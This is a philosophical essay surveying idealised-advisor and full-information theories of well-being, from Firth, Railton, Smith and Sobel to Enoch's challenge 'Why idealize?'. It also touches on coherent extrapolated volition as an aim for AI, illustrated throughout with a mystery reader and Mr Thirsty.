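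In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1982), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the manifest preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences. True preferences are the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for choosing rationally. Harsanyi wanted society to satisfy true preferences, much as the preference purifiers do, but he excluded on moral grounds any that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

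### Judges who are not the person

Roderick Firth proposed that moral statements get their meaning from the reactions of an ideal observer, who is not a version of anyone in particular. The observer is omniscient and "omnipercipient", meaning that he can picture every non-moral fact as vividly as if he were there. He is also disinterested, so the mystery reader can't expect him to take her side. He could settle whether she may finish her chapter while a friend waits for her at the station, but Firth did not design him to judge what would make a good evening for her.

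In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. This does not require knowing every fact. To value something, in his sense, is to desire to desire it, so an addict who desires his drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. By "we" Lewis meant roughly the speaker and people with similar dispositions, so creatures unlike us could have different values.

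### When idealising removes the reason

Becoming ideal can change what a person needs. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, discusses Mr Thirsty, who wants gin and believes that his glass contains it, when it actually contains petrol. He has an excellent reason to find out what is in the glass, but a fully informed Mr Thirsty would already know and so would have no wish to find out.

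A small calculation shows why. Suppose that gin is worth 1 to him, petrol −20 and leaving the glass alone 0, and that he gives gin a probability p. If he asks first, he will drink only if it is gin, which is worth p on average. If he doesn't ask, drinking is worth p − 20(1 − p), or 21p − 20, and he can always leave the glass alone for 0. Asking is therefore worth

$$V(p) = p - \max(0,\; 21p - 20)$$

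This is 0.9 at p = 0.9 and 0.2 at p = 0.99. But it is exactly zero at p = 0 and p = 1, and full information always moves p to one of those two values.

Shope (1978) called the general mistake the conditional fallacy. A philosopher defines a statement by a conditional, "if *a* happened, *b* would happen", and overlooks that *a* might itself change whether the statement is true. Suppose someone defines "she is awake" as "if a friend knocked loudly, she would answer". A light sleeper meets this definition even while asleep, because the knock would wake her.

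Robert Johnson made the charge against theories of reasons in 1999. In Mr Thirsty's case, the error runs in the opposite direction. He has a reason to ask, but the conditional is false because he would no longer have that reason if he were fully informed. In *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, Sobel (2001) calls reasons "fragile" when the actual person has them but the ideal one does not.

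### From example to advice

Even when a person could try to act on the wishes of their ideal self, doing so can cause serious harm. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, discusses a case that Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that he wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But if he walks over in his current state, he won't be able to stop himself from hitting his opponent, so he should leave the court and calm down.

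Smith (1995), in *Internal Reasons*, distinguished two ways of consulting the ideal player. Call the actual person A, the idealised version A⁺ and the actual person's circumstances C. On the example model, A has a reason to do x if

$$A^+ \text{ wants } A^+ \text{ to do } x$$

and on the advice model, A has a reason to do x if

$$A^+ \text{ wants } A \text{ to do } x \text{ in } C$$

On the example model, the angry player should cross the court and shake hands, because that is what his ideal self would want to do. On the advice model, his temper is part of the circumstances C, so his ideal self wants him to leave. The ideal Mr Thirsty can likewise want the actual one to ask about the glass, though the ideal one has no need to ask.

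Peter Railton had already used the advice model in two papers of 1986. He held that a person's good consists in what he would "want himself to want", or to pursue, if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in his thinking or in choosing means to his ends. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, wants him to want clear fluids. Sobel notes that Railton presented the account as a way of tracking a person's good. Lonnie-Plus's wants reveal what is good for Lonnie but do not make it good, so a realist about value could use the account too.

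Sobel also finds a problem with asking what the ideal self would want the actual self to want. The ideal self might want the actual self to want one thing only because this will bring about another. An insomniac may fall asleep more easily if he tries to stay awake, but it doesn't follow that staying awake is good for him. Similarly, a mystery reader enjoys being fooled most if she is trying to catch the murderer, so her ideal self may want her to want the solution but hope she doesn't find it before the last chapter. Sobel suggests avoiding this problem by asking what life the ideal self wants the actual self to have.

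On Smith's own account, a person has a reason to do something in her circumstances if her fully rational self would want her to do it there. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has revised her desires until they form a coherent whole that she can justify. Smith added that all fully rational people would have to agree about what anyone in the same circumstances should do. This leaves room for taste, because preferring beer to wine can be part of the circumstances. According to Sobel, Smith thought the best explanation of such agreement would be that there are moral truths, though very unobvious ones.

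### Extrapolating everyone at once

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as an aim for a powerful AI. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his extrapolated volition is to get box B. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, if those wishes are clear and predictable and meet no strong disagreement. Yudkowsky allowed that humanity might not want anything in this sense.

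He intended the AI to do this once, as a first step that might, for instance, settle what goals a more powerful successor should have. The proposal is a method of finding out what people value rather than a definition of value, so it could be useful even if its answers were only roughly right. Unlike Brandt's treatment, it also uses people's own ideals, so a reader who is ashamed of liking whodunits might have an extrapolated self who no longer likes them.

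| Account | Who is idealised | How | Attitude that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | The person, now | Foresees and imagines the results of every option | What he would desire and seek |
| Firth | An observer who is nobody in particular | Knows and pictures all non-moral facts, without bias or passion | Moral reaction |
| Rawls | The person | Reflects carefully on what each plan of life would be like | Choice of a plan |
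| Brandt | The person | Dwells vividly and repeatedly on available facts | Desires that survive |
| Harsanyi | The person | Has all relevant facts, great care and the right state of mind | Preferences |
| Railton | The person | Has full, vivid information and makes no errors | What he wants his actual self to want |
| Lewis | The speaker and people like her | Imagine the thing as fully as possible | Desire to desire it |
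| Smith | Every rational agent | Has true beliefs and coherent, justified desires | Shared desire about what the actual person does |
| Yudkowsky | Humanity | Knows more, thinks faster, is closer to its own ideals | Wishes that agree |

The difference between example and advice also matters for whole societies. Suppose the extrapolated people know so much that they no longer need schools. If the AI asked what they wanted for themselves, it might close the schools. It would probably keep the schools open if it instead gave them an accurate picture of present-day people and asked what they wanted for those people.

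### What the advisor takes as given

The advisor has to accept some of the actual person's psychology, or the advice won't suit that person. Someone who enjoys Russian novels may have a reason to spend the summer reading *War and Peace* that someone who dislikes novels doesn't have. But the advisor shouldn't accept Mr Thirsty's desire to drink from his glass. Tubert separates such cases by asking whether a desire depends on other desires. Wanting to catch the number 5 bus may depend on wanting to go to the beach, and it should disappear if the bus doesn't go there. Someone who simply wakes up longing for the beach has what Tubert calls an unmotivated desire. The advisor must treat a person's abilities and unmotivated desires as part of that person's circumstances.

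A mystery reader's love of surprise is probably unmotivated. If she wants a book without realising that she has read it under another title, her advisor can drop that wish and still accept the love of surprise. Tubert's rule therefore keeps the right desires in her case. But applying it requires knowing how her desires depend on one another, and her behaviour alone may not reveal that.

The rule also accepts some desires that people would be glad to lose. Brandt's treatment might cure the man who fears dogs. Tubert's advisor, however, has to start from his aversion if it doesn't depend on other desires. The advisor can still recommend the treatment if the man also longs to walk in the park.

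Taking people's capacities as given is more controversial. One might think the squash player does have a reason to shake hands, even though he can't do it safely. Tubert replies that advice has to respect what the other person can do, since nobody would advise a friend to get to work on time by spreading her wings and flying. That reply is easier to accept about squash than about serious wrongs. Kate Manne defends a related theory, on which a person has a reason to do something only if an ideal advisor could reason her into some motivation to do it. According to Hyun, Manne admits that on her theory a callous husband who beats his wife may have no reason to change. Someone who rejects that conclusion about reasons could still use the advice model to work out what is good for the person being advised.

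### Lending someone an unread book

On the example model, the ideal reader already knows that the doctor did it and doesn't want to read the novel for its surprise, so the surprise has no value for the actual reader either. Likewise, a self that knows everything doesn't want to attend lectures or run experiments to learn, and it would follow that nobody has any reason to.

Sidgwick's formula could mean that the idealised person chooses for herself or for her actual self. To imagine the last chapter of a detective novel fully, a reader has to know what happens in it. If she then chooses for herself, the chapter can no longer surprise her, but if she chooses for her actual self, who doesn't know the ending, she can want that self to be surprised. Lewis's conditions make the value of this surprise easier to account for, since a reader can imagine being fooled without learning who did it.

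In the advice model, a person's idealised self chooses for her actual self, who knows less. An idealised self who knows how a mystery novel ends can still want her actual self to read it, suspect the vicar and reach the last chapter before anyone tells her the truth.

Robertson discusses "finkish" objections, which concern reasons that disappear when the person learns the facts behind them. In Mark Schroeder's example, Nate hates parties but loves successful surprise parties, and one is waiting for him in the next room. He has a reason to go in, but telling him about the party would destroy that reason. The advice model can allow for this because it only requires Nate's ideal self to want him to go in, not to tell him why.

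Manne's advisor, by contrast, has to talk, so Manne keeps the conversation short. The advisor could tell Mr Thirsty that the glass doesn't contain what he thinks, ask if he would like to know what is in it, and recommend that he find out. One could recommend a whodunit in the same way. But Hyun imagines Ms Introvert, who is lonely and has good reason to call an old friend, but is exhausted for weeks by even the shortest conversation. By the time her advisor has finished, she no longer wants to talk to anyone, so Manne's version still commits the conditional fallacy.

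Johnson objects that the advice model avoids such trouble only by separating reasons from motivation. The ideal self's desire concerns what the actual person should do, so it need not move either of them to act. The angry squash player may not be moved by his reason to leave the court, and his calm ideal self has no such reason. Tubert replies that the advisor starts from desires the actual person already has, so that person could act on the advice even if he doesn't. Tubert tests this by asking whether there is a possible situation in which the person, in the same circumstances, acts for that reason. The surprise party case seems to fail the test because Nate's circumstances include not knowing about the party. But he could act on the vaguer thought that he will enjoy what is in the next room, and the reader can act on a friend's word that the book is good.

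An advisor who knows everything may have no reason to recommend learning. If a film starts at twenty to eight, the advisor may only want the actual person to be at the cinema by then, which the person could manage by luck without looking up the time. The advisor will recommend looking it up only if he treats the person's ignorance, like the squash player's temper, as something he has to take into account. That seems reasonable, but it makes learning valuable only as a means. If a mathematician wants to discover a proof, her advisor has to want her to find it herself, not just to have it.

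### Why the advisor would care

Full information doesn't guarantee that the ideal self cares about the actual one. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) compares the two selves to neighbours. John wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often, but that doesn't show that cleaning it is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if an ideal self wants a life of leisure for itself and a life of hard work for the actual self, we should conclude that the ideal self is perverse, not that hard work is good for the actual self.

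Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, which the account was supposed to define. Shemmer also considers an advisor who wants the actual self to have whatever the advisor wants for itself, except things the actual self wouldn't enjoy. An advisor who loves fine wine would then not recommend it to an actual self who can't taste the difference. Shemmer objects that this proposal relies on the notions of pleasure and well-being that the account was meant to explain. The proposal would also fail for suspense, because the all-knowing advisor may not want suspense for itself, and the proposal only removes things from what the advisor wants for itself.

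Shemmer proposes instead that the advice must be something the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, meaning that someone she has good reason to trust could see the justification for it. Suppose the facts permit but don't require converting to a religion, and a man's ideal self has converted. If it would be unreasonable for the man to convert, his ideal self can't justifiably want him to. The same rule would protect the mystery reader from an ideal self that had taken up number theory as a matter of taste. But it only rules out bad advice, and doesn't make the advisor want her to have a good evening. Shemmer argues that even the best interpretation of Railton's view, with this constraint, doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

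Railton gave the advisor another reason to care. In "Moral Realism" he asked what the ideal self would want the actual self to want if the ideal self were to find itself in the actual self's position. The advisor can then give good advice out of self-interest, without needing benevolence. If an ideal reader expected to wake up tomorrow knowing nothing about the murder, with the novel beside her bed, she might leave herself a note that recommended the book and didn't mention the doctor. But she would have to look forward to being fooled and understand what suspense is like for someone who doesn't know the ending. An agent that had always known every ending might be unable to do that. The actual reader could also ask, as David Enoch has asked idealising subjectivists, why an idealised self's wants should count at all.

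The advice model also needs two different selves. If the reader actually became ideal, A and A⁺ would be the same person. She would have no other self to advise, and the two models would give the same verdict.

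## Whether an idealised self could know and compare what it must

Some theories define a person's good by what an idealised version of her would want. To recommend a detective novel for the evening, this idealised self would have to know what reading it is like for someone who can't guess the murderer. It would also have to know what she would get from a concert or a long walk, because the novel is her best choice only if it is better than the alternatives. To judge which life is best for her, a single mind would have to know from the inside every life she could lead and compare them all.

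If a woman of forty chooses between two options once a year until she is eighty, she has about 1.1 trillion possible futures, and living through them one by one would take some 3,000 times the age of the universe. Loeb objects that learning enough would take lifetimes. In the online essay *Against utilitarianism*, a writer known as Gwern replies that a problem for humans need not be a problem for a sufficiently powerful agent, and that the ideal agent has unlimited memory and time by definition. Loeb thinks such a mind would break the laws of psychology. Gwern answers that physics allows many kinds of non-human mind. But even an agent with unlimited memory and time might be unable to find out some things.

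### Learning about a life from a report

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that defining well-being by fully informed preferences is unworkable. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On these theories, the best life for a person is the one her idealised self would rank highest for her.
2. To rank the lives correctly, the idealised self must know what each of them is like.
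3. A report is not enough to show what some lives are like. The idealised self has to live them.
4. If it lives them one after another and remembers the earlier ones, its memories change the later ones.
5. If it forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all its memories at the end, it has to judge the lives from a point of view unlike those from which it lived them, and it may judge them wrongly.
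6. So no idealised self can rank all the lives correctly, and the theories fail to say what is best for the person.

The third step is plausible for small things. Someone who has never eaten an oyster can read everything about oysters and still not know whether she would like one. But an advisor with full information would know that she would like it, and perhaps he needs nothing more. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 thesis that an advisor could assess a life without adopting the point of view of the person living it, and doubted that knowing what something is like has much to do with evaluating it.

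This is convincing about oysters but less so about lives that change the standards people judge by. Suppose an advisor knows that a woman would find life deeply fulfilling either as a nun or as a jazz singer. As a nun, she would think the singer's life shallow, and as a singer, she would think the nun's life empty. The advisor can't work out which life is better for the woman, who is so far neither, by learning more about what she would think of herself in each.

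### Living the lives in series

If the idealised self has to live the lives, it can do so with or without its memories of the others. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, illustrates the problem with keeping them. Suppose that many of the lives open to someone include the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963. The news is a shock in the first of these lives, but in the next the idealised self remembers it, and by the tenth it expects the announcement. It has then learned what it is like to hear the news for the tenth time, which doesn't happen in any of those lives.

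The same is true of any first experience, such as reading a whodunit for the first time, and of lives shaped by what the person never finds out. A villager, for example, may be contented partly because she has never heard of any other way to live. An idealised self that remembers being an actress in Paris could move into her cottage and milk her goats, but it would experience that life as someone who had given up Paris. Living the same life several times doesn't help either, because, as Loeb points out, repetition can make people bored, bitter or indifferent.

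An agent with unlimited memory is therefore poorly suited to sampling values that depend on having limits. It could read every mystery ever written and, after the first few thousand, have no idea how they affect a beginner.

### Living the lives with amnesia

Amnesia removes this difficulty. The idealised self forgets everything, lives the villager's whole life without knowing that it is anyone else, and then forgets that life before living the actress's. After the last life, all the memories return. Campbell compares the process to a dream that seems real while it lasts and that the dreamer recalls vividly on waking.

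Sobel objects that, on waking, suddenly recollecting a life from a very different point of view may be so unlike living it that the idealised self cannot judge it fairly. Suppose that in one life a reader spends a happy evening certain that the vicar did it and delighted with her own cleverness. The idealised self recalls the delight, but it also knows about the doctor and has been a detective in several other lives, so it may find the memory embarrassing.

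Campbell tries to prevent this by giving the idealised self a memory that preserves how each moment felt at the time, whatever it thinks of that moment later. The idealised self would then remember how pleased the reader was. But it would still have to decide how much weight to give pleasure in a mistaken theory relative to other pleasures, and it can decide that only from the point of view it has after waking.

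Sobel also suggests that the process might drive the idealised self insane. Gwern thinks this obviously treats an ideal agent as if it were human. One could require the idealised self to stay sane. But Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, who examined Sobel's arguments for their bearing on coherent extrapolated volition, point out that any self similar enough to the person to set the standard for her good might go mad. A self that could calmly remember a trillion lives might have very little in common with her.

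This fits a more general worry of Sobel's, which Murphy (1999) reports, that people can value things as they do largely because of the limits that idealisation removes. For example, a woman with time for only one career has to decide whether she cares more about music or medicine. If she could have every career in turn and remember them all, she might never need to decide, and it isn't clear that she would then have the preference the theory relies on.

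### Lives that need different people

Rosati argues that the advisor's character is a problem as well as its memory. A person can eat licorice or peach ice cream without acquiring new tastes. But she can fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others only if she is responsive to them, and a life of resolute obtuseness only if she is the sort of person who doesn't notice them. An advisor who could appreciate both lives would have to change so completely between the two that it would have no settled personality from which to prefer either.

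Detective stories pose a small version of this problem, since they reward both gullibility and shrewdness. An advisor could change from gullible to shrewd while reading, as a human reader does, but it would have to give its verdict at some point, and the verdict might depend on which it was then.

In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) objects that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an ideal advisor leads to vexing problems, not that such an advisor is impossible. Campbell concedes that nobody could, at the same moment, fully appreciate a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it. He replies that the same is true of tasting chocolate and strawberry, yet people compare them every day. That is a fair point about simultaneity, but Rosati's worry is about who makes the comparison. Someone who tastes chocolate and then strawberry remains the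 same person, whereas the sadist and the philanthropist would disagree about what makes an experience good.

Rosati also argues that an advisor could exist and still have no authority over the person it advises. For example, a woman may freely point out her friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her advisor must empathise with them, and it will then want her to stop. But if she has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of her wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

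Beaulieu (1997) answers a related charge, that these theories reduce a person to her current motives and so cannot handle questions about what kind of person to be. He replies that her ideals are among her motives. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, her advisor will support that wish. If she has no such wish, this reply does not apply to her. Sarch (2010) rejects an assumption behind Rosati's argument, that something can be good in itself for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments that Rosati gives for views of this kind and concludes that none succeeds. Without that assumption, empathy might be good for the blunt woman even if she could never care about it. But then it becomes less clear why anyone should consult an idealised version of her. As Loeb observes, much of the appeal of these theories comes from the thought that a person's good depends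 on something in herself.

### The same facts told in different ways

Brandt's treatment avoids the problem of living many lives because it only requires the person to dwell vividly on the facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, points out that one can represent the same facts in many ways, which may affect desire differently. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 out of 100 die. She can also show him a photograph of someone dancing at a wedding a year after the operation, or a film of the incision. All of these are accurate, and the photograph and the film are both vivid, but the patient may want the operation after seeing the photograph and refuse it after seeing the film.

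Showing him both doesn't necessarily help, since he has to see them in some order and for some length of time. Loeb's point about repetition applies too. The film may frighten the patient the first time he watches it and bore him by the fiftieth. Brandt's theory has to specify how many viewings it takes for the patient's reaction to reveal what he rationally wants, and the facts about the operation don't determine that number.

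Brandt counts only the facts available in the person's own day. This keeps the task manageable, but Loeb thinks it makes a person's good depend implausibly on the date. If nobody yet knew that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's desire to smoke could survive Brandt's treatment, and smoking would then be part of his good until the research came out.

Velleman raised a further problem with the condition "if he knew everything". No human can know everything, so a person would have to change a great deal to meet the condition, and he could change in many different ways. He might gain a larger memory, think faster or lose the squeamishness that stops him from reading about surgery. Each change might leave him with different desires, so there may be no fact about what he would want if he knew everything. Similarly, there may be no fact about what Hamlet would have done for a living if he had been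 born in Chicago.

### Whether the advisor would wish the person dead

An idealised self that could know and compare every life might still be too used to its own condition to judge an ordinary life. Sobel suggests that it might see the actual person's life as we would see the prospect of living with severe brain damage after an accident. Someone who imagines such an accident may say that she would rather be dead. The idealised self, which never forgets or reasons badly, might think the same about living as she does now.

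Sobel doesn't assume that advising death is always wrong. He worries that the idealised self would be reacting to how far the person's life falls short of its own, which doesn't show whether her life is good for her.

Suppose the idealised self's life is worth 100, the ordinary person's life 10 and death 0. From the idealised self's position, the ordinary life is a loss of 90 and death is a loss of 100. Psychologists have found that people typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, but doubling both numbers still leaves death as the worse option. The idealised self would advise death only if it made the mistake of counting the ordinary life as a loss of 90 and death as no loss. An agent with coherent preferences would not measure two options from different starting points, so this version of the objection applies only to a badly idealised advisor.

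The objection is harder to answer if the idealised self thinks her life is worth less than nothing. It might find it degrading to enjoy an evening of being wrong about a vicar. Neither information nor coherence rules out that value judgement.

One participant in an online discussion of Sobel's argument suggested that such an advisor would tell her to become ideal herself instead of dying. But the advice has to suit her circumstances, and she may have no way to become ideal. If she did become ideal, she might be unable to enjoy the novels she had asked about.

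### Too many idealised selves

Even if one idealised self could do all this, a person may have more than one. Sobel observes that people's outlooks change over their lives. If Susan is fifty, we could idealise her as she was at five, as she was at twenty or as she is now, and these idealised selves may disagree. She may be wisest at the end of her life, but she has many possible futures and would be a different person at the end of each.

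Carlsmith argues that a person might reach different destinations from the same starting point, because the order in which she learns things may fix where she ends up. Suppose someone choosing between the arts and business starts out undecided, at 0. A summer in a theatre moves her one unit towards the arts, and a summer in a bank moves her one unit towards business. Suppose also that once she leans one way, experiences that pull the other way have only half their usual effect. If she starts in the theatre, she ends up half a unit in favour of the arts:

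$$0 + 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If she starts in the bank, she ends up favouring business by half a unit, even though she has had the same two summers in both cases.

If she were estimating what bankers earn, letting the order affect her estimate would be an error, and faultless inference would remove it. But the summer in the theatre may have changed what she cares about. If she has come to love acting, she makes no obvious mistake in finding the bank duller than she would have in June.

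The philosopher Alex Horne argues that this kind of indeterminacy is a bigger problem for idealising subjectivism than its supporters realise. Idealisation adds to a person's options, whereas supporters might expect it to reduce them because it removes desires that rest on mistakes. For example, a man who has never heard of kiwi fruit has a reason to try it if he would love it, and the same may be true of Morris dancing and many careers.

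Horne's main example is a woman called Greenie, who wants health, happiness, interesting work and good relationships, but most of all wants to protect the environment. She might do equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology. A realist about value can at least rule out a career in eco-terrorism, because there are reasons not to kill people whatever Greenie wants. An idealising subjectivist can't rule it out so easily, because a coherent, fully informed Greenie might find terrorism exciting and meaningful, and make many friends among other terrorists.

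If one idealised self can appreciate all these lives and likes them equally, it gives Greenie no way to choose. If no single self can appreciate them all, she has several idealised selves with incompatible ideas of what is good for her, and some of these selves find the others repulsive.

One could give priority to the idealised self that keeps the most of Greenie's present values. Horne objects that several selves may be equally close to her, and that which is closest depends on whether one counts her values or weighs them by strength. He also thinks the proposal gives too much importance to the values she happens to start with. She was idealised because those values may rest on ignorance and confusion, so it is odd to prefer the self that changes them least.

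### Doing without a complete ranking

These arguments threaten theories on which every question about how a person should live has a correct answer, but a theory might not need to go that far. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* points out that a good definition of baldness doesn't settle whether some people are bald. Similarly, if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for her. Someone who already believes that apple pie and lemon sorbet can be on a par should not be surprised if two careers can be too.

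Another commenter imagines two people who live for a single day. Alice spends it reading a good book, while angry baboons beat Bob up. Surely we can judge that Alice has the better life. Sobel's argument doesn't imply otherwise, because a method can settle some cases without settling all of them. For example, anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is "stop" will stop, even though no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

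One could therefore accept only the verdicts that all or nearly all of a person's idealised selves share. However Mr Thirsty learns about the petrol in his glass, his idealised self won't want his actual self to drink it. However one idealises the customer on the expensive energy tariff, she will want the same electricity for less money. The mystery reader's idealised selves will probably agree that, if she reads the novel, nobody should tell her the ending first. But they may not agree that she should spend her life reading novels, since those that have taken up number theory may think it a waste.

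Norlin similarly suggests that Rosati's arguments, which apply to theories on which the advisor knows everything about a person's options, may not apply if the advisor knows only as much as the person herself is capable of knowing. Murphy also thinks a more modest information requirement might avoid both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Such an advisor could remain recognisably the reader, but it would be a bounded agent, so it could not tell us whether a mind without limits would see any good in surprise.

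Campbell keeps the ambitious idealisation but gives the idealised self an easier question. It lives each life with amnesia, as many times as it likes, and reports only which of two lives felt more satisfying from the inside. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins, one for each that is too close to call and none for each it loses. Suppose the idealised self can't tell X from Y or Y from Z, but can tell that X is more satisfying than Z. X then gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, Y gets 1 + 1 = 2 and Z gets 0 + 1 = 1. X ranks above Y although the idealised self couldn't tell them apart directly, which makes sense if satisfaction lies on a scale and Y was close enough to Z to be confused with it.

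Campbell expects different idealised selves to converge on this ranking, because how satisfying a life feels is a fact about that life. Even a laboratory rat might be able to tell which of two experiences it enjoyed more. His view answers much of the worry about conflicting advisors, but he acknowledges that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and that the idea of living it might horrify her. She could learn from his ranking which life would feel best, but she would still have to decide how much that matters.

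Muehlhauser and Williamson respond to the disagreement by letting the selves negotiate. They adapt an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, so that several versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, form a parliament that votes and trades. No member has to live more than one life, so there is no need for amnesia. They accept that this may not work as a definition of what is good for someone. They propose it as a way for an AI to find out what a person values with reasonable accuracy, so some errors are acceptable.

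A parliament has its own problems. No member has experienced all the lives, so each may misjudge how good its own life is compared with the others. If most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, most members could be mad if they were chosen at random. Simulating the members in enough detail might also create people to whom the AI had obligations. And the parliament could still conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

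The result may also depend on how the members vote. Suppose seven of Greenie's idealised selves rank three careers:

| Number of selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Terrorist | Investor | Biologist |
| 2 | Biologist | Investor | Terrorist |
| 2 | Investor | Biologist | Terrorist |

If each self votes only for its first choice, the terrorist wins with three votes, and the investor and the biologist get two each. If each self gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, the investor wins with 9 points, and the terrorist and the biologist get 6 each. Horne suspects that a points system like this would tend to favour moderate options, and he thinks philosophers could probably find a voting rule that settles most cases. But he objects that Greenie could never work out the result, and might reasonably not care about it if she could. The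 selves that voted for the investor may have done so for reasons that contradict one another.

Horne prefers to let the actual Greenie choose. He proposes that she do what one particular idealised self wants her to do, the one she would choose to become if she could see them all. He compares that self to a trustee, who acts in her interests but doesn't take orders from her. She can't follow the biologist on Monday and the investor on Tuesday, because by Tuesday she is already committed to biology, and any self that recommends investing has to consider what she would lose by switching.

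Giving the final choice to the one badly informed version of Greenie may seem strange. Horne replies that she can't choose an irrational candidate, because all of them are already coherent and fully informed. He adds that people make similar choices when they pick a role model or turn down a job because they don't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in it.

But Greenie would have to understand the candidates well enough to choose between them. If nobody can appreciate both the terrorist's life and the biologist's, she can't either. She also has less memory and imagination than the idealised selves whose disagreement she is supposed to settle. Horne needs a definite fact about whom she would choose, but her choice might depend on which candidate she met first.

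## Why the wants of an idealised self should count

Even if Greenie's idealised selves all agreed, she could still ask why she should do what they want. The mystery reader could ask the same question even if she knew for certain that her idealised self would give up novels for number theory. Knowing this may teach her a lot about her idealised self without helping her decide how to spend Thursday evening.

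A patient takes her doctor's advice because the doctor knows what will cure her, and what will cure her doesn't depend on what the doctor wants. Idealising subjectivists can't explain the authority of a person's idealised self this way, because they hold that its wants make things good for that person.

### The watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, compared idealising a person with improving a watch. Someone who wants to know the time can make her watch more reliable by charging the battery or having a jeweller clean the mechanism. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and she would have no such reason to charge it. His argument against idealising subjectivists runs roughly as follows:

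1. Subjectivists hold that a person's attitudes make things good for her. The attitudes do not track something that is good for her anyway.
2. The simplest version of the view counts the attitudes she actually has, but it often gives the wrong answer, because people want things that do them no good.
3. Idealised attitudes give better answers.
4. The natural reason to prefer a corrected response to an uncorrected one is that it tracks some independent fact more reliably.
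5. Subjectivists can't give this reason without abandoning the first step.
6. They have no other good reason.
7. So they must either accept the wrong answers or idealise without a justification.

The sixth step is the hardest to establish, since nobody can survey every possible reason. Enoch examines the reasons he finds in the literature and challenges his opponents to produce another. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) summarises them. One is that idealised accounts get the cases right. Enoch replies that many theories could in principle fit the cases, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another comes from Lewis, who thought that people already idealise. Someone unsure about moving to the country, for example, tries to picture a wet February there and trusts her wishes more afterwards. Enoch accepts that people deliberate like this, but thinks they do it because they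 believe, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent fact about whether moving would be good and that imagining it vividly helps them find that fact.

Enoch concedes that idealisation is easier to defend for a revisionist subjectivist, who says that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offers a replacement that keeps the useful parts. This is a large concession because, as Sobel notes, Lewis, Brandt, Railton and Williams all offered their theories in this spirit.

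A realist about value can accept Enoch's argument and still distrust an all-knowing self that is indifferent to suspense. For a realist, idealising a person is worthwhile only if it makes her a better judge. Knowing every ending might improve a reader's judgement of most things but remove her ability to tell that suspense is good. The realist would then need other evidence that suspense is good, and the obvious evidence is that people with limited knowledge enjoy it.

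### Wanting pineapple as it is

Sobel accepts Enoch's challenge and offers a reason he thinks was obvious all along. Pineapple could be good for a man who would love it, even if he has never tasted it and has no desire to. Conversely, a woman might desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. According to Sobel, in a sense she wants the marriage she falsely imagines rather than the one she would get. If she knew exactly what the real marriage would be like and still wanted it, her desire would be more truly for that marriage.

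If wanting something is what makes it good for a person, then it matters whether she really wants it. Sobel argues that subjectivism itself therefore gives subjectivists a reason to idealise. The facts that the idealised self has to get right are about what her options would be like, including how they would feel, and not about which of them are good.

Sobel compares idealising with a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream. The experimenters might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, test her when she is equally hungry, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can also run the test double-blind so that nobody steers the result. Each precaution helps her taste the ice cream as it is, and none depends on one flavour being correct whatever she thinks of it. Sobel also doubts that subjectivists idealise in order to rig the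 results. It is notoriously hard to know what a fully informed person would want, so someone trying to rig the results would choose a more predictable procedure.

Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel. His reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, starts again from the fact that philosophers who explain value by people's responses rarely count every response people actually have. The ice cream test may not be an example of this, because the taster presumably already wanted to enjoy her ice cream and the test helps her do so. It is harder to say what purpose information serves when it changes what someone wants for its own sake. Suppose a man cares about his family's good name but would stop caring if he vividly imagined how soon everyone will forget it. He always knew that people forget, so he has no false beliefs about this. Sobel could say that the man's desire wasn't fully responsive to its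 object. But a critic can ask why only fully responsive desires should count, and a subjectivist can't answer that they are better guides to what is good.

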